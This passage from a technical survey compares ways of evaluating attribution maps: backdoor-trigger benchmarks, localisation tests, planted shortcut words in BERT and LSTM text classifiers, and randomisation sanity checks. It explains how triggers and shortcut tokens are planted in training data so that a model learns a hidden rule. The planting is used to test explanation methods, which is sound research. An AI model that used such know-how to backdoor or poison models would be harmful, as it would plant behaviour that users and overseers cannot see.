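The training uses a backdoor attack, a technique from computer security. The attacker stamps a small pattern, called the trigger, on some of the training images and changes their labels to one target class. After training, the network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns almost any image with the trigger to the target class.

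*Towards Faithful XAI Evaluation via Generalization-Limited Backdoor Watermark* (Ya, Li and colleagues, 2024) used the same idea in another benchmark, where the trigger was a white square of 3 by 3 pixels in the corner of CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 91.73 per cent of ordinary test images correctly and assigned 97.39 per cent of the images with the square to the target class.

Let $c_i$ be the value of pixel $i$ in the clean image, $t_i$ its value in the trigger, and $m_i$ a mask that is 1 on the trigger and 0 elsewhere. The triggered image is then

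$$x_i = (1 - m_i)\,c_i + m_i\,t_i$$

The clean and triggered images differ only where the mask is 1, so if the network's outputs for them differ, the trigger pixels must be responsible. With an ordinary photograph, we can't be this certain which pixels are responsible for the output.

### Attack success rate and trigger recall

BackX replaces the highest-scoring pixels of the triggered image with the pixels at the same positions in the clean image. If the map is good, the first replacements destroy the trigger, and the network returns to its original answer.

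The attack success rate is the share of triggered images that the network still assigns to the target class after $k$ replacements:

$$\text{ASR}(k) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{the prediction for image } n \text{ is the target class}\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of images. A lower rate means a better attribution method. Trigger recall is the share of the trigger's pixels that are among the $k$ highest-scoring pixels, so a higher value is better.

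Other deletion tests cover pixels with grey or black squares, which can produce images unlike the training data. Replacing pixels with their clean values reduces this problem. Replacing a background pixel changes nothing, so a poor map leads to useless replacements but does not damage the image, and replacing the whole trigger produces an ordinary image. An image with a half-erased trigger may still be unlike anything in the training data.

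The two measures can disagree. Suppose a trigger has nine pixels, but the network relies on only three of them. A map that ranks those three first and then background pixels has a recall of 33 per cent, yet removing its top-ranked pixels stops the attack. A map that ranks the other six first and then background pixels has a recall of 67 per cent, but removing its top-ranked pixels leaves the attack intact. Attack success rate is the better measure here because it depends on what the network does, while recall counts every trigger pixel, including those the network doesn't use.

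### Whether the network learned the trigger it was shown

Ya and colleagues tested a related assumption, that only the original trigger can activate the backdoor. They started from 1,000 random patterns and searched for others that would make the model assign images to the target class. Many of the patterns they found were far from the original trigger's position but activated the backdoor more strongly.

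They then used three of these patterns per dataset as triggers and measured how well each attribution method located them, and the ranking changed. LIME fits a simple model to the network's outputs for altered copies of the image, while feature ablation removes groups of pixels and records the effect. On GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, LIME's average rank worsened from 1.25 to 3.00, and feature ablation's improved from 2.75 to 1.33.

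Ya and colleagues changed the training to make the network depend more closely on the intended trigger. At each step, they searched for a pattern that activated the backdoor but overlapped little with the original trigger, then trained the network to give images with this pattern their true labels. Most of the alternative patterns they found afterwards were close to the original trigger. The change lowered accuracy on ordinary images from 91.73 to 78.33 per cent on CIFAR-10 and from 97.57 to 93.89 per cent on GTSRB.

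Alternative triggers are a smaller problem for BackX's attack success rate than for its recall. Even if a pattern in another corner could also activate the backdoor, the test image contains only the planted trigger, so restoring that trigger's pixels still returns the clean image exactly. The problem is larger for recall because a network that responds to many patterns may have learned only a fragment of the planted trigger.

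### Nine methods with signed and absolute scores

Yang and colleagues used this benchmark to compare signed and absolute scores on CIFAR-10, GTSRB and ImageNet. They tested two CAM-based methods, three gradient-based methods and four integration-based methods. For this comparison, they removed the ReLU from the CAM maps.

| Family | Effect of absolute scores | Scores chosen for the ranking |
|---|---|---|
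| Gradient-based (3 methods) | Better for every method on every dataset | Absolute |
| CAM-based (Grad-CAM and FullGrad) | Little change for Grad-CAM; better or worse for FullGrad, depending on the dataset | Signed |
| Integration-based (4 methods) | Less useful on datasets with darker images | Signed |

BackX plots the differences in a chart. Their direction is consistent only for the gradient-based methods, where it is the same in all nine combinations of method and dataset.

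The trigger may explain why the sign hardly matters for Grad-CAM. Taking absolute values changes which regions rank highest only if some negative score is larger in magnitude than the leading positive ones. A trigger that overrides everything else in the photograph should produce a strong positive score at its own position. The choice between absolute and signed scores could matter more in a photograph of a cat and a dog, where evidence against the class can be as strong as evidence for it.

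### A first-order explanation

A short calculation, separate from Yang and colleagues' own analysis, suggests why the gradient-based methods need absolute scores. Let $f$ be the logit of the target class. When the benchmark replaces pixel $i$ of the triggered image with its clean value, the output falls by approximately

$$d_i \approx (x_i - c_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The plain gradient contains only the second factor, so it measures how sensitive the network is to the pixel but not how far or in which direction the benchmark will change the pixel's value. If the trigger made a pixel darker, the first factor is negative, so a negative gradient means that the pixel supports the target class.

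Consider a linear model with one light trigger pixel, one dark trigger pixel and one background pixel, with gradients of 4, −4 and 1. In the clean image, all three have a brightness of 0.7:

| Pixel | Brightness with trigger | Gradient | Drop when replaced | IG, black baseline | IG, clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light trigger pixel | 1.0 | 4 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| Dark trigger pixel | 0.2 | −4 | 2.0 | −0.8 | 2.0 |
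| Background pixel | 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |

With two replacements, the signed gradient selects the light trigger pixel and the background pixel, and replacing them lowers the output by 1.2. The absolute gradient selects both trigger pixels, and replacing them lowers the output by 3.2, the largest drop possible.

IG has the missing factor, but it measures each pixel's distance from its own baseline $b_i$ and not from the clean image. In a linear model, the difference between the IG score and the drop is

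$$(x_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} - (x_i - c_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = (c_i - b_i)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

This error disappears if the baseline is the clean image, as the last column of the table shows. With a black baseline, the error is proportional to the brightness of the clean image. In the example, signed IG makes the same mistake as the signed gradient. Absolute IG corrects it by ranking the dark pixel just above the background.

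If the clean image had a brightness of 0.3 instead of 0.7, the drops would be 2.8 for the light trigger pixel and 0.4 for the dark one. Signed IG would still choose the wrong second pixel, but the first two replacements would produce a drop of 2.8 out of a possible 3.2. Using absolute scores would add only 0.4, compared with 2.0 in the brighter image. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' observation that the integration-based methods depend less on absolute scores when images are darker.

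By the same calculation, the gradient-based methods should also gain less from absolute scores as images get darker, because the signed gradient selects the same two pixels as signed IG in both images. Brightness values are never negative, so multiplying a gradient by the distance from a black baseline can reduce a dark pixel's score but cannot correct its sign. Absolute scores help the gradient-based methods on all three datasets, which is compatible with a smaller gain on the darker ones, but confirming the prediction would require the sizes of the gains.

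A real backdoor is also unlikely to be linear. The network may respond most strongly when a trigger pixel has exactly the brightness it had during training. Suppose that brightness is 0.4 and the pixel contributes

$$f = -10\,(x - 0.4)^2$$

If image compression changes the pixel slightly, to 0.38 or 0.42, its gradient is 0.4 or −0.4 respectively. In both cases, replacing the pixel with a clean value of 0.9 lowers the output by about 2.5, and IG with a black baseline gives it a score of about 1.6, because the detector's output is higher near 0.4 than at black. The sign of the gradient is therefore unstable where the trigger works best, while the sign of the IG score is stable and correct even though the clean image is bright. Taking absolute values removes the gradient's instability but leaves it small.

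### Normalisation and the choice of baseline

Normalisation does not change the drop in the first-order formula, because subtracting the average leaves the difference between the triggered and clean pixels the same and the rescaling cancels, as it does for gradient times input. But if the software normalises the image and then uses a baseline of zeros, the baseline is the average colour instead of black.

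If the baseline is the average brightness, 0.5, the IG scores in the bright example become 2.0, 1.2 and 0.2. All three have the right sign, and the first two replacements remove the whole trigger without absolute scores. If the clean image is darker than average, the dark trigger pixel can be lighter than the clean pixel but still darker than the baseline, and IG then reverses the sign of the drop. With this baseline, the error is smallest for images of average brightness and grows as images become darker. So the explanation for Yang and colleagues' pattern applies only if the baseline is black in the original pixel values.

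It also does not apply directly to an integration-based method with a different kind of baseline. If IG-U's random baselines range evenly from black to white, their average is mid-grey, and in a linear model the average score is the same as with a mid-grey baseline. Such a method should do best when the clean image is close to mid-grey. Separate results for each integration-based method would be more informative here than a trend for the whole family.

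Yang and colleagues cite *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* as the source for IG-U. That article interprets an IG score near zero as a sign that the feature did not influence the output. With a black baseline, however, a black trigger pixel scores zero even if restoring its clean value would stop the attack. The article plots absolute values, taken after summing scores, so the signed IG scores used in a benchmark can differ from the values shown in published heatmaps.

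### Logits or probabilities

Yang and colleagues identify a second confounding factor besides how the scores are processed, namely whether the map explains the class's logit or its probability.

In a backdoor test, the difference matters because a trigger can work by raising the logit of the target class or by lowering the logit of the original class. Suppose a clean image has a target logit of 2 and an original-class logit of 6. One trigger pixel, P, raises the target logit by 3, and another, Q, lowers the original-class logit by 5. With both present, the target logit is 5 and the original-class logit is 1, so the attack succeeds.

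A perfect map of the target logit gives P a score of 3 and Q a score of 0. The benchmark therefore replaces P first, but the logits are then 2 and 1, and the network still predicts the target class. Replacing Q first would have changed the logits to 5 and 6 and stopped the attack. Absolute scores do not help, because Q has no effect on the target logit and still scores 0.

For a map of the probability in a two-class model, let $z_t$ and $z_o$ be the logits of the target and original classes, and $p$ the probability of the target. Then

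$$\frac{\partial p}{\partial x_i} = p(1-p)\left(\frac{\partial z_t}{\partial x_i} - \frac{\partial z_o}{\partial x_i}\right)$$

The bracket includes Q's effect, which helps in a test that depends on which class wins. For the plain gradient, the factor $p(1-p)$ is the same for every pixel, so it does not change the ranking. It does change averages such as SmoothGrad, because it varies between noisy copies. The factor is about 0.000045 for a copy in which the target logit leads by 10 and about 0.197, over 4,000 times as large, for one in which it leads by 1. The average therefore mostly reflects the copies in which noise has nearly destroyed the trigger.

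The IG path has a similar imbalance, because most of the change in probability happens where the two classes are close. A test of signed against absolute scores should therefore use the same output for both. Otherwise, a change in ranking could come from Q's influence or the weighting of the copies rather than from the sign.

### Choosing the rule and the ranking on the same benchmark

Yang and colleagues used results on BackX to choose one form of score for each family of methods, then ranked the methods on BackX. A critic could object that they fitted their choice of scores to the test.

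The objection has little force for the gradient-based family. If the sign made no difference and the nine comparisons were independent, all nine would favour the same form only once in 256 times. They are not independent, because similar methods explain the same networks. If the three methods always favoured the same form on a given dataset, there would be only three independent comparisons, and these would agree by chance one time in four. But Yang and colleagues would also have made the same choice if they had looked at any one of the three datasets and ranked the methods on the other two. Smilkov and colleagues had earlier preferred absolute gradients on photographs, which gives the choice some support from outside the benchmark.

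Grad-CAM gets almost the same result with absolute or signed scores. For FullGrad, the better form depends on the dataset, so a researcher who chose the form on one dataset might put FullGrad at a disadvantage on another. The integration-based methods have the same problem if the datasets differ in brightness. Hesse and colleagues' IDSDS results are another reason to be cautious about using one rule for this family, since IG-SG, unlike IG and IG-U, did better with absolute scores.

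Yang and colleagues could reply that any comparison must use some form of score, and that using the same form for every method would penalise whole families. Signed scores for all nine methods would rank the gradient-based methods lower than the information in their scores justifies. Choosing the form by family also leaves less room for fitting the choice to the results than choosing it for each method, since three families with two options each allow 8 combinations and nine methods allow 512.

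Another part of the objection concerns Local Path Integration (LPI), an integration-based method. Three of the four BackX researchers also wrote *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), which introduced LPI and reported that it consistently outperformed existing path-based methods with two classifiers on ImageNet. The paper also introduced DiffID, a measure that uses the difference between an insertion test and a deletion test. A ranking that includes LPI thus involves a method, a benchmark and a scoring rule from largely the same group.

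This overlap is a reason for an independent replication, but it is not evidence that the rule favours LPI. Competing integration-based methods also use signed scores, and the gradient-based methods use the form that suits them better. If absolute scores would help LPI on a bright dataset, the rule puts LPI at a disadvantage there. Reporting results for all nine methods with both signed and absolute scores would show how much LPI's position depends on the rule.

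Ya and colleagues instead used absolute gradients for every method, on the ground that positive and negative influences are both important. They were revising a 2021 backdoor benchmark by Lin and colleagues, which had used absolute gradients for only some methods. Their rule does not depend on the results, so nobody can say it was fitted to them. Their reason is weaker in this setting, however, because the benchmark is meant to identify pixels that support the target class, and a pixel with a reliably negative contribution does not support it.

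They made two other changes at the same time. The original benchmark selected every pixel above a fixed score and drew a box around the selection. The revised version selects as many top-scoring pixels as the trigger contains and compares them with the trigger directly. Both versions measure the overlap as the area that the selection and the trigger share, divided by the area that they cover together. These are the average ranks of seven methods over four triggers, in the original version and then in the revised one:

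| Method | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 5.25 / 4.75 | 2.75 / 4.50 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 3.00 / 4.75 | 3.75 / 4.50 |
| Grad-CAM | 6.25 / 7.00 | 6.50 / 7.00 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3.25 / 4.50 | 3.75 / 5.00 |
| Occlusion | 1.50 / 2.00 | 2.50 / 2.00 |
| Feature ablation | 2.50 / 3.00 | 2.25 / 2.75 |
| LIME | 6.25 / 1.00 | 6.50 / 1.25 |

LIME moves from last or joint last place to first, but this is weak evidence about the effect of the sign. Ya and colleagues say that replacing the fixed threshold had the largest effect of the three changes, and they do not report a version in which only the sign differs.

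In the revised results, the plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation also have the same overlap to three decimals for all four triggers on both datasets, although they treat negative gradients differently inside the network. The software may have failed to apply Guided Backpropagation's extra step. If so, the table compares six methods instead of seven.

Grad-CAM's last place may also be due more to the size of the trigger than to the sign of Grad-CAM's scores. Its overlap is between 0.000 and 0.012 for every trigger in the revised version. When software enlarges Grad-CAM's coarse grid, the highest point can land a few pixels away from a small trigger, and a near miss adds nothing to the overlap score. A near miss doesn't help with attack success rate at first either, since restoring nearby background pixels does nothing, but Grad-CAM's result can improve as the number of replacements grows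 and the selected area spreads over the trigger.

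## Tests against a known image region or a known word

BackX checks whether the highest scores fall on a planted trigger. Localisation tests check whether the highest scores fall on an object whose outline is known. These tests don't alter the image, so unfamiliar test images cannot distort the result, but they are valid only if the model relies on the outlined object.

### Counting only the positive scores

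*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (2022) describes a test called GridPG, which joins photographs of different classes into a grid of $n \times n$ cells. A map that explains the class of one photograph should place its scores in that photograph's cell. The test measures the cell's share of all positive scores:

$$L = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{cell}} \max(0, s_i)}{\sum_{i \in \text{grid}} \max(0, s_i)}$$

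A perfect map gets 1, and a map with the same positive score everywhere gets $1/n^2$. The grid contains only photographs that the network classifies confidently, each from a different class, so the other cells should hold no evidence for the class being explained. They may well hold evidence against it, in which case a negative score there is correct and should not lower the result.

The assumption can fail when classes share features. In one grid with two breeds of dog, the second dog influenced the output for the first dog's class. A map that gives positive scores to both dogs may describe the network accurately, but it loses points.

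A four-pixel image shows how much the treatment of the sign matters. The object covers pixels A and B, and C and D are background. Map X scores pixels A, B, C and D as 3, 2, 1 and −4. Map Y swaps the scores of B and D, so its scores are 3, −4, 1 and 2.

| Scores used | Object's share, map X | Object's share, map Y | Top two pixels, map X | Top two pixels, map Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 2.5 | −0.5 | A, B | A, D |
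| Absolute | 0.5 | 0.7 | D, A | B, A |
| Positive part | 0.83 | 0.5 | A, B | A, D |

The signed shares are meaningless as proportions because positive and negative scores cancel in the total. A test of this kind therefore needs non-negative scores. Map X ranks higher if negative scores are set to zero, but map Y ranks higher if absolute values are used.

The correct order depends on the attribution method. If these are IG scores, the −4 in map X could mark a dog that counts against the class "cat", so it should be left out. If they are plain gradients, the −4 in map Y could mark a dark pixel that is strong evidence for the class. A benchmark that counts only positive scores would discard that evidence, and can therefore underrate plain gradient maps.

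The pointing game depends less on the sign because it uses only the highest point of the map. Taking absolute values changes the result only if some negative score is larger in magnitude than every positive one. This happens in map X, where the highest point moves from the object to the background.

Ties for the highest-scoring pixel can matter more. Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, counts a hit if any of the tied pixels lies on the object. Methods such as LIME and KernelSHAP give every pixel in a segment of the image the same score, so hundreds or thousands of pixels can tie for first place. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports that picking one of the tied pixels at random removed most of the advantage of LIME and KernelSHAP. When every map was first averaged over cells of 16 by 16 pixels, the leading methods' results were closer together.

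### Known objects in CLEVR-XAI

In an ordinary photograph, the network may use the background. CLEVR-XAI, the benchmark by Arras and colleagues, reduces this risk with computer-generated scenes of 3 to 10 objects on a plain grey surface and questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The software that generates each question also identifies the object in question, so no one has to label the correct region by hand. The benchmark has 39,761 questions about a single object and 100,000 more complex ones.

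Arras and colleagues want to know where the relevant pixels are, whatever their colour, so they require maps with one non-negative score per pixel. None of their ten rules for combining the colour channels can return a negative score, but the rules differ in whether they count a negative channel score as importance or as zero. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) compares four rules. The average and the largest value can be negative, while the largest absolute value and the root mean square cannot. The paper warns that combining the channels may change the meaning of the explanation.

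These are the results for correctly answered questions about a single object. Each number is an average over the questions, with the channel rule and the version of the method that gave the best result:

| Method | Share of the total score on the object | Share of the top pixels on the object |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| IG | 0.71 | 0.53 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 |
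| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 |

LRP, or layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score back through the network one layer at a time. The order of the methods is similar in both columns, although Guided Backpropagation overtakes SmoothGrad in the second. The columns differ in both channel rule and measure, so this change can't be attributed to the sign alone. Arras and colleagues report only the best rule for each method, so their results don't show how much worse a method would score under another rule. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (2022) instead reports CLEVR-XAI results under two fixed rules. One sums the squares of the positive channel scores, and the other takes the largest absolute score.

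For the first column, IG did best when negative channel scores were set to zero before squaring. The negative scores must therefore have been less concentrated on the object than the positive ones, which suggests that the sign of an IG score carries information.

The plain gradient scored best when it was squared before the channel rule squared it again, so the share depends on fourth powers. In the earlier example, squaring raised the object's share from 75 to 90 per cent, and fourth powers would raise it to about 99 per cent. The gradient's 0.49 therefore benefits from more squaring than IG's 0.71.

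For the share of the total score, SmoothGrad worked best when the gradients were squared before averaging. For the share of the top pixels, which squaring can't inflate, ordinary SmoothGrad did better, with the absolute value taken only after averaging. The second result differs from ROAR, where SmoothGrad-Squared was far ahead, and it fits the view that changes of sign between noisy copies are mostly noise.

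Other choices, such as the baseline for IG, had larger effects than these. IG's results in the table use a grey baseline, the average colour of the training images. With a black baseline, IG scored only 0.27 on both measures, below gradient times input, probably because the grey surface differs from black, so the background also receives attribution scores.

Grad-CAM's poor result is probably due more to the small size of the objects than to the removal of negative scores. The network's last convolutional layer divides an image of 128 by 128 pixels into a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so each position covers about 330 pixels, while the average target object covers 428. For objects larger than 1,000 pixels, Grad-CAM's share of the top pixels rose from 0.17 to 0.55, the same as the plain gradient's.

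The test also doesn't show whether a score outside the target is a mistake. IG placed 97 per cent of its total on objects, so almost all of the score outside the target fell on other objects. To find the tiny cyan sphere, the network may have to check that the other objects are not tiny, cyan or spheres.

### Planted words in text

A language model represents each word, or part of a word, by a long list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient for a word is therefore also a list, and researchers have to reduce it to one score, much as they combine the three colour channels of a pixel. Let $g_1, \dots, g_m$ be the gradient for a word and $e_1, \dots, e_m$ its embedding. Three common reductions are the L2 norm, the mean and the dot product:

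$$\sqrt{\sum_j g_j^2}, \qquad \frac{1}{m}\sum_j g_j, \qquad \sum_j g_j e_j$$

The norm of a word's gradient discards the sign, while the mean and the dot product with the word's embedding keep it. The dot product is the text version of gradient times input. For a gradient of (3, −4), the norm is 5 and the mean is −0.5. The dot product is 7 if the embedding is (1, −1) and −7 if it is (−1, 1).

*Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) describes a film review in which the name "eastwood" had the highest score of all the words under the L2 norm and the lowest under the dot product. The two results are consistent if the name counts strongly against the predicted class.

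To find out which scores are more useful, they planted words that determine the answer. They took three datasets, two of film reviews and one of Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, and added 20 per cent more examples with special words inserted at random positions. They used three kinds of shortcut:

- A single word determines the label.
- A word determines the label only if a certain other word is also present.
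- Two words determine the label by the order in which they appear.

They trained two kinds of network on the enlarged datasets: BERT, which is a transformer, and an LSTM, an older design that reads a text word by word. On test sets where every example contained the shortcut, accuracy was at least 99.7 per cent. Networks trained without the shortcut got 50 per cent on the same examples, no better than guessing, so the others must have relied on the planted words.

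The main measure is precision: the share of the planted words that appear among the top-scoring words, where the number of top words equals the number of planted ones. These are the averages over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut, with the better-performing baseline for IG on each network:

| Method | Sign | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | Discarded | 0.98 | 0.61 |
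| LIME | Kept | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| IG | Kept | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Gradient times input (dot product) | Kept | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Gradient, mean | Kept | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The L2 norm ranked first on BERT and second to last on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because its residual connections let information skip layers. On the LSTM, the norm had a precision of about 0.5 for every two-word shortcut, which suggests that it typically found one of the words and missed the other.

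Some researchers had rejected the norm because it has no sign. Bastings and colleagues reply that it was the most useful method for finding shortcuts in BERT. I find the reply convincing for this purpose, since a developer looking for a suspicious word first needs to know which words the network relies on. But the norm doesn't help a developer who wants to know which class a word supports.

However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the sign, because the norm and the dot product also differ in whether they use the embedding, and the absolute value of the dot product was not tested. The target cannot explain the dot product's failure on BERT either. A single planted word that determines the label supports the predicted class, so a correct signed score should rank it first. The dot product did this every time on the LSTM, but its precision on BERT was between 0.29 and 0.59.

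A possible cause is BERT's treatment of embeddings. As each vector enters the network, BERT subtracts the mean of the vector's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. Adding a constant to all the numbers, or multiplying them all by the same positive factor, therefore barely changes the output. If Bastings and colleagues took the gradient just before this step, its mean and its dot product with the vector would be close to zero, and rounding error would mostly determine their signs. The gradient's norm would be unaffected. This would also explain why IG with a baseline of zeros had exactly the same precision as the dot product in all nine tests on BERT, since shrinking a vector towards zero would barely change the output.

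On the LSTM, the mean also depends on the arbitrary signs of the embedding numbers. Reversing the sign of one embedding number for every word, and of the weights that multiply it, leaves the network's output, the norm and the dot product unchanged. In the earlier example, however, it changes the gradient from (3, −4) to (3, 4) and the mean from −0.5 to 3.5. The mean's poor results are therefore weak evidence against signed scores in general.

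### Restoring the gradient's sign inside a method

Another localisation test selects every pixel that scores above a threshold and measures the overlap with the object as intersection over union (IoU), the ratio of shared to combined area, which Ya and colleagues also used for triggers. In *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Aksoy (2025) tested seven methods on 500 photographs of skin lesions, with scores rescaled to 0–1. LIME rose from fourth at a threshold of 0.3 to first at 0.7 because its IoU was 0.157 at both, while every other method's fell. Aksoy therefore recommends combining the results over many thresholds.

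Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, average over 19 thresholds, from 0.05 to 0.95. Their method, ERIG, follows a path from a black baseline to the image, as IG does. At each step $k$, it divides the change in output, $\delta f^{(k)}$, among the pixels:

$$s_i = \sum_k w_i^{(k)}\,\delta f^{(k)}, \qquad w_i^{(k)} = \frac{e^{(g_i^{(k)})^2/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{(g_j^{(k)})^2/\tau}}$$

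Here $g_i^{(k)}$ is the gradient for pixel $i$ at that step, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour large gradients. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so the scores satisfy completeness. Squaring removes the gradient's sign from the weights, but a pixel's score can still be negative if most of its weight is at steps where the output falls.

The signed variant multiplies each weight by the sign of the gradient at that step, which differs from keeping or removing the signs in the finished map. Suppose the output rises by 1 at each of two steps, and an object pixel and a background pixel have gradients of equal size throughout. Each pixel has a weight of 0.5 at each step, so ERIG gives both a score of 1. If the object's gradient is positive at both steps but the background's changes from positive to negative, the signed variant gives the object 1 and the background 0. Taking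 absolute values of the ERIG map would leave both scores at 1. The signed variant also loses completeness, because its scores sum to 1 although the output rose by 2.

Each cell below gives the result for ERIG, then for the signed variant. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the selection classifies correctly as object or background, and F1 is another measure of overlap. Lower is better for deletion, and higher is better in the other columns.

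| Network | IoU | F1 | Pixel accuracy | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.19 / 0.26 | 0.71 / 0.51 | 0.69 / 0.41 | 0.49 / 0.75 |
| EVA-02 | 0.13 / 0.19 | 0.20 / 0.27 | 0.71 / 0.52 | 0.59 / 0.42 | 0.54 / 0.80 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.16 / 0.22 | 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.65 / 0.53 | 0.41 / 0.31 | 0.36 / 0.70 |
| EfficientNet | 0.11 / 0.23 | 0.17 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.51 | 0.45 / 0.41 | 0.46 / 0.71 |
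| ResNet101 | 0.16 / 0.25 | 0.24 / 0.35 | 0.66 / 0.52 | 0.49 / 0.31 | 0.33 / 0.70 |
| DeiT3 | 0.12 / 0.25 | 0.18 / 0.34 | 0.66 / 0.49 | 0.73 / 0.44 | 0.56 / 0.77 |

The signed variant does better on IoU and F1 for all six networks and worse on every other measure. Myana and colleagues explain this by cancellation. Gradients on the object tend to keep the same sign along the path, while those in the background change sign and cancel, as in the two-step example. The signed map therefore fits the object better, but it gives low scores to some pixels that the network responds to, which worsens its results on the insertion and deletion tests.

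The fall in pixel accuracy suggests another possible explanation, which depends on how the software rescales the scores. If it maps the lowest score to 0 and the highest to 1, and the signed scores are spread evenly around zero, a pixel with no effect gets a score near 0.5. About half the thresholds then select almost the whole image, and the other half select very little.

A blank map with a value of 0.5 everywhere shows what rescaling negative scores alone would achieve. It would select the whole image at about half the thresholds and nothing at the rest, so its average pixel accuracy would be about 0.5, close to the signed variant's result on every network. Its average IoU would be half the object's share of the image. On ViT-Base, objects cover about 30 per cent of the image, judging by the pixel accuracy of a method that selected almost nothing, so the blank map's IoU would be about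 0.15. That is higher than ERIG's 0.12 and not far below the signed variant's 0.18. Much of the gain in IoU could therefore come from rescaling.

The order of removal may also exaggerate how much worse the signed variant does on deletion. Myana and colleagues remove pixels from the highest score to the lowest, so pixels with strongly negative scores stay until the end, even if the network is sensitive to them. Ranking the signed variant's finished map by absolute score would remove these pixels early and separate the effect of keeping the sign inside the method from the effect of the final ranking.

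## How ignoring the sign affects tests on randomised networks

Randomisation tests are less demanding than localisation tests, because they check only whether a map changes when the network loses what it has learned. In 2018 one such test led to a dispute about Integrated Gradients (IG), and the outcome depended largely on whether the scores kept their minus signs.

### Randomising a network layer by layer

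In *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working towards the input. After each step they computed an attribution map for the same image and compared it with the original map using Spearman's rank correlation. If a method explains what the network has learned, the two maps should differ, so a low correlation is good.

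They ran the test on 200 ImageNet photographs and 200 MNIST digits, and found that random and trained networks gave maps that looked alike and were highly correlated. They conjectured that the maps mostly reflect low-level structure in the image, which a network's architecture can pick up even with random weights.

### Three correlations for one method

Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test for IG on a small convolutional network and 50 MNIST images, with a black baseline. They attributed the high correlations to two choices in the original analysis, which had taken absolute values and had included the black pixels. Changing these choices gave very different results:

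| Scores | Pixels | Correlation after randomisation |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | All | Near 1 |
| Absolute | Non-black only | About 0.4 |
| Signed | All | 0 |

With this baseline, black pixels score zero in both maps. Among absolute scores, zero is the lowest possible value, so these pixels share the bottom of both rankings and the correlation counts this as agreement. Suppose that a share $p$ of the pixels is black and that the other scores are unrelated. For a large image, the correlation is then

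$$r = \frac{3p}{3p + (1-p)^2}$$

With half the pixels black, this gives 0.86, consistent with the correlation above 0.8 in Sundararajan and Taly's simulation. With 80 per cent black, as in a typical MNIST image, it gives 0.98. Even if randomisation exactly reversed the ranking of the remaining pixels, the correlation would still be 0.97. The test could therefore hardly have given a low value for absolute IG scores on MNIST, whatever happened to the network.

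Leaving out the black pixels removes this effect, but the correlation still doesn't fall to zero. IG multiplies each pixel's brightness by its average gradient, and randomising the network changes only the gradient, so bright pixels tend to have large absolute scores in both maps. To measure this, Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the same images by two unrelated sets of random numbers. The absolute products had an average correlation of 0.424 on the non-black pixels, about the level at which the correlation between the real maps settled. Complete randomisation should therefore produce a correlation of about 0.4 here. This value depends on the spread of brightness within the strokes, since brightness couldn't affect the ranking if every pixel were equally bright.

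Both effects appear in an image of eight pixels, four of them black:

| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient, trained | Score, trained | Average gradient, random | Score, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 4 | 4.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| B | 0.8 | −3 | −2.4 | 1 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.5 | 2 | 1.0 | −7 | −3.5 |
| D | 0.1 | −1 | −0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |
| Four black pixels | 0 | any | 0 | any | 0 |

The sizes of the gradients at A, B, C and D have a rank correlation of exactly zero between the two networks. After multiplication by brightness, the absolute scores of these four pixels correlate at 0.4. Adding the black pixels raises the correlation to 0.92. The signed scores of all eight pixels correlate at only 0.03.

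The signed correlation is low because B and C changed sign and A and D did not. In a signed ranking, the black pixels lie in the middle, with positive scores above them and negative scores below. A pixel that keeps its sign raises the correlation and one that changes sign lowers it, so these effects roughly cancel when half the signs change.

### Which verdicts change

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, expanded the experiment in response to these criticisms and reported the rank correlation both ways. The results for IG and gradient times input depended on the sign:

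| Method | Absolute scores | Signed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| IG | Map stays similar | Correlation falls to about zero |
| Gradient times input | Map stays similar | Correlation falls to about zero |
| Guided Backpropagation | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Almost no change | Almost no change |

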